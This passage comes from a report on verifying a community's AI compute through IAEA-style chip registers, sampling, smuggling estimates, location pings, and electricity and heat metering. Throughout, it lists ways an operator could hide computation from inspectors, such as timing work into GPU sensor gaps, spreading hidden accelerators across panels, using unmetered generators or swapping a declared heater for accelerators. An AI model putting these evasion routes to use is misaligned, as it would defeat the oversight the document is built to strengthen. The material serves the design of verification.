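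During a recount, the staff should move nothing without the inspectors' knowledge. In Baker's scheme, inspectors watch the exits and examine anything taken out of a room they have not yet checked, so that nobody can present the same machines twice.

### How many machines to check

Inspectors may not have time to examine all 10,000 accelerators at every visit, so they check a random sample. IAEA (1982), Part F of the agency's *Safeguards Technical Manual*, gives a formula for the size of the sample, which can be written as

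n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of machines to check, N is the number in the register, d is the number of false entries that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they accept of missing all d. An entry is false if the machine is absent or does not match its description in the register.

If inspectors check n machines out of N, any particular false one escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d false ones escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives N(1 − β^(1/d)), the simpler version of the formula in the agency's current glossary. The term (d − 1)/2 in the longer version corrects for inspectors never drawing the same machine twice. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that an exact calculation would save the IAEA at most three checks in any case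 relevant to its work.

With 10,000 accelerators and a 5% chance of a miss, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| False entries to catch (d) | Share of the list | Checks needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

At ten minutes per check, one inspector would need 49 hours for 294 checks and almost 1,600 hours for 9,500. If there is only one false entry, a random sample must include 95% of the machines to have a 95% chance of finding it.

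The size of the sample depends mainly on the share of entries that are false. In a list of a million machines with 1% false, 299 checks would be enough. If only 100 of the million are false, inspectors need about 29,500. Baker uses a similar formula for a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, and finds that 58,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation that used 100,000 chips, and 580,000 checks would do the same for one that used 10,000. Catching a violation that used 100 chips would take about 58 million checks by the same formula. An inspectorate with a low threshold should therefore draw a separate sample for each community, rather than one sample from all of them.

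A community gains almost nothing by spreading its false entries among several halls if inspectors set the sample size in each hall as if all the false entries might be there. Suppose 60 are in one hall and 40 in another. The chance of missing all 60 is 0.05^0.6, or about 17%, and the chance of missing all 40 is 0.05^0.4, or about 30%, so the chance of missing both groups is still 5%. In the IAEA manual's three examples of splitting a diversion among seven groups of material, the chance of a miss stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

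Grouping by type matters more. The formula assumes that all items are equal. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where items differ and an operator takes all the material from as few of them as possible. Suppose 500 of the community's accelerators were four times as fast as the rest. Removing 25 of those would hide as much computation as removing 100 ordinary ones. If inspectors sampled from the whole list, they would need 1,128 checks to catch 25 false entries. If they treated the fast machines as a separate group, they would need only 56 checks in that group and 279 among the others.

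Inspectors also should not save time by opening fewer servers and checking all eight accelerators in each, because a community that removed accelerators might empty whole servers. Opening 37 servers would cover 296 accelerators, slightly more than the formula requires, but if the community had emptied 13 of the 1,250 servers, inspectors would have only about a 32% chance of opening one of them. The IAEA has special two-stage sampling plans for items that come in containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets.

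Inspectors may select a false machine and still fail to recognise it. If they fail to recognise one in five, the chance of missing all 100 rises from 5% to about 9%. The IAEA matches its instruments to the size of the falsification, using a quick test to expose an empty container and precise measurements to find a small amount missing. An empty accelerator case is easy to spot, but one with half its chips removed might pass until someone ran a speed test.

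A machine may also be more powerful than declared. If a slot listed at 10^15 operations per second contains a chip capable of 4 × 10^15, then 3 × 10^15 operations per second of capacity is undeclared, equivalent to three more accelerators of the listed speed. The owner could slow the chip down during a speed test, so inspectors also need to identify the chip model.

All of these samples are drawn from the list, so they can never include a machine that is not on it. Inspectors therefore also have to count every machine in the room and look up the identifiers of some of them on the list. Baker's appendix has separate inspections for these two checks.

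### From the factory to the scrapyard

A factory prints many copies of an accelerator chip on each silicon wafer. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die, and the share of dies that pass testing is the yield. Another plant joins the working dies to memory and seals them in a package, losing some in the process. The finished accelerator receives its identifier and goes to a buyer, who may later sell, move or scrap it.

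If the community buys its accelerators, the inspectorate can start its account with the finished machines. The manufacturer's record of machines shipped should exactly match the community's record of machines received, and the manufacturer has little reason to help the community hide anything. The inspectorate needs only a few manufacturers to cooperate. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC despite American controls, so even the best-placed manufacturer may not know where its products end up.

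A community that makes its own chips has no independent seller, and the inspectorate has to work out how many accelerators the factory should have produced. The number of finished machines is

wafers started × dies per wafer × wafer yield × packaging yield

Suppose the factory starts 500 wafers with 50 dies each, or 25,000 dies in total. It reports that 50% pass the first test, leaving 12,500, and that 80% of those survive packaging. That gives 10,000 accelerators, which matches the number it declares. If 52% actually passed the first test, the factory made 10,400 accelerators and could have kept 400 undeclared, which is four times the threshold.

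Inspectors will not know the yields exactly. Suppose they estimate the wafer yield as 50% and the packaging yield as 80%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The relative errors are then 2% and 1.25%. If they are independent, the combined error is √(2² + 1.25²), or about 2.4%, which is about 240 accelerators. The item account has become a bulk account, with an error more than twice the amount the inspectorate wants to detect. For a factory making a million accelerators, the same percentage would be about 24,000 accelerators, more than twice the community's declared stock.

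Yield is also easy to misreport. It usually starts low and rises as engineers solve problems, so a factory could report the improvement late. Some dies with a faulty section still work at a lower speed, so people can disagree about what counts as a failure. The IAEA warns about records of waste and discards that an operator can adjust until the books balance, and a factory could use its records of rejected dies in the same way.

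The factory can make the dies countable again by keeping every reject under seal. In the example, 12,500 dies fail the first test and 2,500 fail in packaging, so there should be 15,000 rejects. Good and bad dies together must then add up to 25,000, and no estimate of yield is needed. The inspectors need only check that the rejects are faulty, by retesting a sample of them. If the aim is to detect 100 good dies labelled as bad, the sampling formula gives a sample of 442. The method depends on an accurate count of wafers. To get one, Baker suggests instruments on the production machines, checks on purchases of raw materials, and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the factory.

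When a chip reaches the end of its life, its owner could record it as destroyed but keep it. Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras present at the destruction, or else making owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. Storage makes sense for an agreement about leading AI systems, which need the newest hardware, but much less sense for welfare. An obsolete chip can still run a mind, just more slowly, so a welfare inspectorate would need to see old chips destroyed.

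Baker counts at least five layers of defence against moving many chips to secret places and using them there. He tentatively judges the whole scheme highly reliable, based on the good record of similar nuclear methods. But he considers only violations involving at least 10,000 chips, and a layer that reliably detects these may miss smaller ones.

### How well anyone tracks chips today

Nobody runs an account like this. American export controls restrict which buyers may receive advanced chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 H100s had reached China in breach of these controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

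No one had counted these chips, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that court cases and press reports said had left legal channels or gone missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, assuming that about 25% had been discovered but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave a median of 700,000. The published figure is an average of the two, weighted towards the first.

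The two estimates overlap, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because five cases appear in both. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower and also had wide ranges. These earlier estimates provide limited confirmation, since ChinaTalk started from the center's figures and Epoch AI adapted the center's model of the sellers. Much of the range comes from the share of smuggling that is discovered, which is still largely a guess.

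One of the cases resembles a material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a kind of material unaccounted for (MUF). Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

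These figures show how many chips can go missing when no single body has to know where each one is, but not how well a proper register would work. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is, even when it changes hands several times. It also assesses ways to check a chip's location remotely, and judges the most feasible to be timed signals, or "pings", backed by physical inspections when something looks wrong.

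In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one thousandth of a second must come from within 150 km. In optical fibre, where light is slower, the limit is about 100 km. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software version would probably cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and says it would be more useful alongside a central register. CSET describes the cost of deployment as feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their serious limitations have received too little attention.

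For the example community, the biggest limitation of pings is their precision. Moving an accelerator from the declared hall to an outbuilding 1 km away changes the round trip by at most about seven millionths of a second in air, or ten in fibre, and ordinary delays in the network and the chip could easily hide a difference that small. Pings could therefore rule out a move to another continent but could not confirm that a machine was still in its rack.

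Pings also depend on the chip being switched on and connected, so they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Video inspections could cover some of that gap, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage them or use AI to fabricate the footage. On-site inspections are more trustworthy, but Avellar would reserve them for high-risk cases because of their cost. An inspectorate could use pings to follow machines between communities and rely on seals and visits within each site.

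### The first declaration

Every balance after the first starts from a stock that inspectors have already checked. The first has no such starting point, so if a community left 500 accelerators out of its opening declaration, its later records could still balance.

The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. The IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* recounts that, within days of the signing, member states asked the director general to verify that the declared inventory was complete. The government's initial report listed its nuclear material as of 30 September 1991, according to the IAEA's follow-up report of 1993. South Africa had been enriching uranium for years without full inspection, so inspectors had no earlier list to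 compare it with.

The inspectors tried to reconstruct the missing history. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), all from the agency's safeguards department, describe the work in the *IAEA Bulletin*. A team of senior inspectors began in November 1991 and spent several months comparing the declared material with operating and accounting records from the years when the plants were running. The work took a great deal of labour because the country's nuclear industry was extensive. It also required the government's cooperation, because the inspectors needed to enter closed plants and read old operating records.

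On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once built nuclear weapons. It had assembled six before 1990, according to *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990*, and then dismantled them all. South Africa's 1991 inventory had contained no reference to the programme, according to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center. The IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team and widened the team's task to include the history of the programme. It eventually found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

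An inventory lists only what exists on the day it is taken. Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that the government had dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a list of its nuclear material could be complete in September 1991 without mentioning the weapons. A first declaration of processors would likewise contain no information about the AI systems that ran on them the month before.

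The inspectorate can still reconstruct the hardware inventory. Suppose that manufacturers' records show 10,900 accelerators delivered to the community, and the community has papers for 700 that it sold or scrapped. It should then have 10,200. If inspectors count only 10,000, the other 200 may have broken and been thrown away, or they may be running somewhere else. These missing accelerators already amount to twice the threshold before regular accounting has begun. Repair records, insurance lists, old electricity bills and interviews with former staff might explain some of them. The inspectorate would have to carry the rest forward as a known uncertainty until they were old enough to have probably failed.

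The result depends on how many records survive. South Africa destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about its weapons programme, according to South African History Online, leaving significant gaps in the record. Computer logs are even easier to lose, since many systems delete them automatically after a few months. Communities should therefore agree to preserve their purchase records and logs when they start negotiating a common standard, rather than when it takes effect.

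## Metering electricity and heat

Even a perfect register would show only how many accelerators the community has. To find out how heavily they have been used, inspectors can measure the energy going in and the heat coming out. In a 30-day month, the declared machines use 720 megawatt-hours (MWh) if all are idle and 7,200 MWh if all are busy. A hundred undeclared accelerators running in the same hall would add 100 kW, or 72 MWh over the month. If the community instead ran undeclared work on 100 declared machines that it reported as idle, the increase would be 90 kW, because those machines would have drawn 10 kW anyway. At full load, inspectors therefore need to detect an increase of about 1%.

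### The energy balance

Inspectors can write the energy balance of any bounded space as

energy in − increase in stored energy = heat out + energy exported

Almost all the energy entering a server hall is electricity. Processors turn it into heat as current meets resistance in their transistors and wires, and fans turn it into heat as the air they move slows down. The signals that carry results out of the building remove a negligible amount of energy. Inspectors can therefore measure the same energy twice, once with electricity meters and once with thermometers and flow meters, and a fault in one set of instruments need not affect the other. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a supercomputer that already records both sets of measurements, with separate flow and temperature readings for each of its three main cooling loops.

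Stored energy affects the balance mainly over short periods. A battery that can carry the hall for ten minutes during a power cut holds about 1.7 MWh. Over a month, the difference between a full battery and an empty one averages 2.3 kW. Over the nine-hour balance that an inspectorate might want for very fast minds, it averages 185 kW, nearly twice the threshold, so inspectors would have to read the battery's charge at the start and end of each period. Cooling water also stores energy. Warming 100 tonnes of it by 1 K takes 116 kWh, which would distort an hourly balance but hardly affect a monthly one.

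Exported energy includes electricity that the community sells to the grid and electricity that leaves through a cable to another building. Meters on the cables can measure both if inspectors know where the cables are.

### Where to put the meters

A meter at the site entrance covers everything with very little equipment, but its reading includes cooling, lighting and offices as well as computing. Meters closer to the chips leave less to subtract. Baker and colleagues expect finer measurements to have smaller errors but to need more, and more complicated, equipment. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas metering each chip precisely may mean redesigning the server to fit a device between the chip and its power supply. For the example community, with 32 accelerators in each rack, the choices look like this:

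| Metering point | Meters needed | What the reading includes besides accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One or a few | Cooling, lighting, offices, power-conversion losses and all servers |
| Building | One or a few per building | The same, for one building |
| Rack | 313 | Host processors, fans, power supplies and network equipment |
| Chip | 10,000 | Almost nothing |

Electricity can usefully be metered at points between the building and the rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre that Meta built for 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. Main switchboards rated at around 3 MW feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels that each supply several racks and can carry up to 197.5 kW. The racks' own power supplies consistently overstate consumption as a safety margin, so the engineers correct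 those readings using sensors in the panels.

About 51 such panels could supply the example hall. If the community put all 100 hidden accelerators on one panel, the accelerators would use half its capacity and be easy to find. If it spread them evenly, each panel would carry about two, or 1% of its capacity, and they would be no easier to detect with panel meters than with a site meter. Metering at several levels is still useful because inspectors can compare the readings. If the site meter reads more than the panels, the cooling plant and the known losses combined, somebody may have connected a cable between the meters.

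Accuracy also limits what any of these meters can show. A meter with an error of 0.5% leaves 50 kW uncertain in a load of 10 MW, which is half the threshold. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a more accurate instrument, a calibrated laboratory meter, on a server with four H100s. Its stated error was 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range, which at full range would leave about 11 kW uncertain in 10 MW. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) warns that external meters need dedicated equipment and are hard to install throughout large clusters. An inspectorate could put its best meters on the main supply and cheaper ones on the racks.

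### Cooling overhead

Data-centre operators measure their overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole facility draws divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Babak Falsafi, a professor at the Swiss university EPFL, writes in Computer Architecture Today that the largest cloud companies achieve a PUE below 1.2, and multinational firms that rent out server space achieve one below 1.4. At a PUE of 1.2, the example site would draw 12 MW at full load, including 2 MW for cooling and other overhead.

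An inspectorate with only a site meter would have to divide its reading by the PUE to estimate the power used for computing. If the declared PUE is 1.20 but the true one is 1.19, a reading of 12 MW means 10.08 MW of computing instead of 10 MW, and the difference could power about 84 accelerators. Cooling demand also changes with the weather. At Meta's site it rose in summer and for short intervals exceeded what the planners had allowed for. The inspectorate should therefore meter the cooling plant separately instead of accepting a yearly average.

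Some cooling happens inside the servers, and PUE counts the electricity it uses as computing. Falsafi puts fans at 5–15% of a server's power, depending on the load, so the example hall's fans might use 0.5 to 1.5 MW. If their share rose by one percentage point, perhaps during a hot week, the increase would be about as much power as the 100 hidden accelerators use. Falsafi suggests estimating fan power from fan speed, which most operators can already measure. Even the best power supplies also lose up to a tenth of the electricity as heat before it reaches the chips.

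### Electricity that bypasses the meter

A community that expects inspectors to read its meters may try to power the hidden machines some other way. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and for backup generators without meters. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kWh, and a generator might turn 40% of that into electricity, so 100 accelerators would need 25 litres an hour, or 18,000 litres a month. One large road tanker can deliver that much. The inspectorate should meter each declared generator's output and compare it with the fuel deliveries, since a site that runs its generators only for an hour's test each month would not need a tanker of diesel every month.

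Batteries charged elsewhere and brought in by lorry are less practical. If each holds 4 MWh, the community would have to bring in 18 a month. Rooftop solar panels are easier to overlook, though they would need batteries to keep machines running overnight.

A heat meter can help detect machines that run on a secret, unmetered electricity supply. If those machines share the hall's cooling system, their heat enters the coolant, and more heat would leave the hall than the declared electricity could produce.

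### Measuring heat in the coolant

Inspectors can calculate the heat that a liquid carries away from its flow and its rise in temperature:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Here Q is the heat in watts, ṁ the mass of coolant flowing past each second, c its specific heat (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin) and ΔT the rise in temperature. For water, c is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per kelvin. Removing 10 MW with a rise of 10 K requires a water flow of 10,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 239 kg a second.

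At that flow, an error of either 0.1 K in the temperature rise or 1% in the flow changes the measured heat by 100 kW, the draw of 100 busy accelerators. Removing the same heat with half the flow would double the temperature rise to 20 K, and a 0.1 K error would then change the measurement by only 50 kW. A 1% flow error would still change it by 100 kW, because that error is proportional to the total heat.

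Ordinary heat meters are not accurate enough. *information on monitoring requirements for space heaters* gives the permitted errors for class 3, the lowest certified class and the typical one for meters in homes. At its rated flow and a 10 K temperature rise, a class 3 meter designed for differences as small as 3 K is allowed errors of about 3% in the flow, 1.4% in the temperature difference and 0.8% in the calculation. These add up to over 5%, or more than 500 kW at the example site. To match the 50 kW error of a 0.5% electricity meter, the inspectorate could allow an error of 0.25% in the flow and 0.025 K in the temperature difference.

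The inspectorate also needs to know which coolant is in the pipes, because many cooling loops contain glycol, which lowers the specific heat by several per cent. If the community claimed to use a glycol mixture but filled the loop with water, inspectors would underestimate the heat by the same percentage, so they should sample the coolant.

A more serious problem is that some of the heat never enters the liquid. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) models a site where liquid cools mainly the processors, while air cools the memory, storage and voltage regulators. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) adds liquid cooling to a building simulation program, and in its model even part of the processors' heat escapes into the room. If a tenth of the heat in the example hall went into the air, a meter on the liquid alone would miss 1 MW.

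Measurements show how hard it is to account for all the metered electricity as heat. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (2019) reports on a cluster whose supplier insulated the racks and used liquid to cool everything, including the power supplies and network switches. The coolant carried away heat equal to only about 90% of the metered electricity. The gap did not grow when the incoming water was warmer, which suggests that the insulation worked but makes it harder to say where the other tenth went. In the example hall, 1,000 busy accelerators would draw a tenth of the electricity.

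Inspectors could test the heat meters by placing an electric heater of known power in the cooling loop. If a 100 kW heater raises the reading by only 90 kW, they know how much to correct the meter. The IAEA has calibrated instruments on site similarly. *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories* (Dowdy, Robba and colleagues) describes a portable monitor that inspectors used to check operators' records of reactor power. It measures neutrons leaking through a reactor's shield and compares them with the leakage during a period when the inspectors had confirmed the power.

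The IAEA's coolant monitor for research reactors is a closer model. *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* explains that the monitor gives the total energy produced and doesn't depend on radiation readings, which change when operators rearrange the core. The IAEA keeps the electronics of its unattended instruments in cabinets that reveal tampering, with backup power, and tests each system for at least 90 days before installing it. Inspectors can use the results to plan their visits, since knowing how much plutonium a reactor has made lets them adjust how often they inspect it, according to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*.

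Air is much harder to meter than water. Removing 10 MW with a 10 K rise in air temperature would take about 1,000 kg of air a second, or more than 800 cubic metres, spread over many fans and vents with uneven temperatures. Meta's site has this problem because it has no central liquid cooling. Liquid carries heat from the chips to nearby racks of equipment, which release it into the air of the hall. An inspectorate that wants a useful heat balance may have to require liquid cooling in new halls.

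### The sensors inside the GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs already contain power sensors, and using them would save the inspectorate the cost of thousands of meters. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested these sensors on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power at chosen intervals, and used it to work out how often each sensor updates and how long a period each reading covers. For the GPUs they had physical access to, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and compared its readings with the sensor's.

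Nvidia promised accuracy within 5 watts in its documentation, but the researchers found the error was usually within 5% of the power drawn, or up to 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. The sensor measures the voltage across a small resistor that carries the current, so a resistor slightly off its nominal value makes every reading wrong by the same percentage. If every sensor at the example site read 5% low, 500 kW would be missing from the account. The errors varied between cards with no clear pattern, so they may partly cancel out over 10,000 machines, but the researchers caution that this is not guaranteed.

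They also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 covered only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When they ran nine real workloads on an A100 and an RTX 3090 and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. They cut this error to about 5% by repeating each workload, inserting short delays so that the sensor measured different parts of it, and discarding the first readings. An inspectorate couldn't ask a community to repeat a month's work. A hostile operator might also work out when the sensor was active and schedule hidden work for the other 75 milliseconds.

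Newer hardware has not clearly solved the problem. On the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU, Yang and colleagues found that the readings covered only 20% of the GPU's activity and 10% of the CPU's. One reading that appeared to be for the GPU alone also included the CPU. Many data-centre GPUs now have a hardware counter that adds up energy, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) prefers it to the one-second power averages, which are too coarse for short events. The counter avoids gaps between readings only if its sensor measures continuously, and it does not correct errors caused by an inaccurate resistor. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) adds that most workstation and consumer cards, which a community might use outside its data centre, lack the counter.

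*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared the power sensor in an RTX 5080, from Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, with a smart plug that measured the whole computer. In normal runs, each extra watt on the sensor corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the plug. The plug reading should have risen by more than one watt, because the computer's power supply wastes some energy. Either the sensor read slightly high or the discrepancy had another cause. The plug was more useful for detecting work on the computer's ordinary processor, which added as much as 230 watts in some runs without appearing in the GPU's readings. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) lists other consumption that GPU sensors miss, including fans, power supplies and storage.

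Even a perfect built-in sensor would be poor evidence against a dishonest owner. Its readings pass through software on the owner's machine, which could alter them. Hobbyists have also bypassed the sensor's resistor with a better conductor, so that the sensor registers less current and the card draws more power than its limit allows. An accelerator missing from the register would send the inspectorate no readings. The inspectorate therefore needs its own meters to find discrepancies, though built-in sensors can help to explain them.

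Detailed power readings may reveal what the community's programs do, so the meters must not become a way to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs on site under supervision, and that the owner open a random sample of the meters to check for unauthorised functions. Sealed or tamper-evident cases would protect the remaining meters.

### What real servers draw

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) shows that an inspectorate can be misled if it multiplies the number of servers by their rated power instead of using meters. The researchers measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model, and while it ran a stress test meant to push the whole server to its limit. The GPU load in the table is the figure the software reported,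 which does not show what share of the possible operations the GPUs performed.

| Activity | Median draw of server (kW) | Draw per GPU (kW) | GPU load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 | 0.23 | – |
| Image training, 512 images at a time | 4.68 | 0.59 | 36% |
| Image training, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 | 0.78 | 77% |
| Language-model training | 7.92 | 0.99 | 93% |
| Stress test, GPUs and host processors | 8.43 | 1.05 | 100% |
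| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 | 1.28 | – |

The example's 1 kW for a busy accelerator is close to these results, but its 0.1 kW for an idle one is less than half the measured figure. With real H100s, 100 machines falsely reported as idle would therefore add about 76 kW instead of 90 kW.

The gap between rated and measured power is much larger. The example's 10,000 accelerators would fill 1,250 of these servers. Their combined rating is 12.75 MW, but they would draw 10.5 MW even at the power measured in the stress test. If inspectors accepted the rated figure as normal, the community could run over 2,000 more accelerators without exceeding it. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) found that estimates from rated power differed from measured training power by 27–37%. Estimates from a model fitted to measurements were still off by 11.5% on average, which would be more than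 1 MW at the example site.

Operators can also change how much power a busy machine draws. Meta's engineers calculated that their site would do the most work if they capped each GB200 at 80% of its 1.2 kW maximum and installed more of them. The inspectorate should record such limits in the register and check them during visits.

### When the two readings agree

Suppose the electricity meters show an average of 8.00 MW over a month and the heat meters show 8.30 MW. If the instruments are accurate enough to rule out an error of that size, about 300 kW is entering the hall without passing through an electricity meter. If the heat meters show 7.70 MW instead, some electricity may be leaving by cable, or heat may be escaping into the air.

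Agreement between the two readings makes both of these explanations less likely. It shows that all the energy the hall's cooling system removed had come through the electricity meters, within the error of the less accurate reading. A heat meter with a 5% error can confirm the reading of a 0.5% electricity meter only to within about 5%. The readings are also less independent if inspectors used one to calibrate the other. For example, if inspectors had accepted a 90% ratio of heat to electricity as normal when they first arrived, the baseline would have included any power that a cable was already carrying to a secret building. The heater test avoids this problem because it uses a separate source of known power.

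The electricity and heat readings can agree even when some computing is hidden. A locked room with its own generator and air conditioner adds to neither reading, and undeclared work on declared machines raises both equally. The meters also give the same readings for a 100 kW electric heater as for 100 busy accelerators, so a community could declare the heater, switch it off and run the accelerators in its place. Even a correct energy total doesn't show how much computing took place. In the tests by Latif and colleagues, the same image-training task used 123 kWh when the server processed 512 images at a time and 30 kWh when it processed 4,096.

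## Converting chip-hours and energy into computation

The inspectorate's threshold is a number of operations, but the register and the meters record chip-hours (one accelerator running for one hour) and kilowatt-hours. No fixed rate converts either into operations. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum possible operations that it actually performs, can range from below 1% to about 90%. In the community's 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, the chips could therefore have performed 2.6 × 10^23 operations at 1% utilisation or 2.3 × 10^25 at 90%. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, these totals are equivalent to 8 and 740 mind-years.

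Utilisation is often low because the arithmetic units are waiting for data. When a chatbot reads a long question, it can process all the words together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. When it writes its answer one word at a time, the chip must fetch most of the model from memory for each word and does little arithmetic with what it fetches. Both kinds of work would look the same in a log of chip-hours.

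Inspectors also have to decide which operations to count. Software that trains an AI model often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later, because that can be quicker than fetching them from memory. Model utilisation is the share of the chip's capacity used for the operations the task requires, counting each once, while hardware utilisation also counts the repeats. Suppose a job requires 100 operations and the chip repeats 30 of them. If the chip could have performed 260 operations in the time the whole job took, its model utilisation is 38% and its hardware utilisation is 50%. Inspectors who compare the community's declaration with power meter readings have to allow for the repeats, because they use power but aren't part of the declared task.

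### Energy per operation

At full speed, the example accelerator uses 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation. On real chips, the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU. They had the chip multiply grids of numbers with known dimensions, so they knew exactly how many operations each test involved. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of numbers and two arrangements of the data in memory. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a difference of about 25 times.

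| What the operator can change | Spread in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit decimals | 13.5 times |
| The numbers themselves (zeros are cheapest) | 1.88 times |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 times |
| Clock speed | About 1.5 times (assumed) |

Formats with more bits use more circuitry for each operation. The values being multiplied also affect energy use, because a transistor uses most of its energy when it switches, and multiplying zeros switches very few transistors. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers could not control their machine's clock speed, so they estimated its effect from the voltages such chips normally use.

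Memory made little difference because the test program did a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetched. Reading main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading memory on the chip, so a program that constantly fetches new data could use far more energy per operation. The operator makes all of these choices, and a meter outside the chip cannot detect any of them. Physics limits how much computation a joule allows, but that limit doesn't help to choose between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules.

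### Counting chip-hours

Baker and colleagues set out three methods of compute accounting, their term for working out how much computation the declared workloads leave unexplained. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator would argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The remainder can be thousands of chips for a ban on large AI training runs, but it has to be under 100 for the example community.

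The simplest method assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × model utilisation)

Suppose the community declares workloads that required 9 × 10^24 operations this month. An accelerator can perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and inspectors think this work could achieve at most 50% model utilisation. At that rate, the declared work accounts for 5.0 million chip-hours. If power meters show 5.4 million active chip-hours, 400,000 are unexplained, equivalent to 556 accelerators running all month.

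An honest community could produce the same gap by achieving 46% utilisation instead of 50%. If inspectors assumed 46% to avoid this false alarm, a community that secretly achieved 50% could use the 400,000 chip-hours it saved for hidden minds. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate of utilisation, so that a clever operator gains nothing by exceeding it. They would base the estimate on what is achievable in practice, to protect honest operators, and offer technical help to anyone who falls short. For AI training, inspectors can draw on many earlier results, in which utilisation of about 50% is common.

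For this method, the meters only have to show whether a machine was active. The result depends almost entirely on the utilisation figure. The inspectors also need to check the chip's peak speed themselves, because a manufacturer in the same community might understate it.

### Multiplying energy by efficiency

Inspectors can instead estimate the operations that the hardware performed from the power it drew:

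total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P is the power in watts at each moment, e is the number of operations the chip performs per joule, and the integral adds up the results over the month. If e never changed, the total would simply be the energy multiplied by e. Inspectors compare this total with

operations explained = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation / model utilisation)

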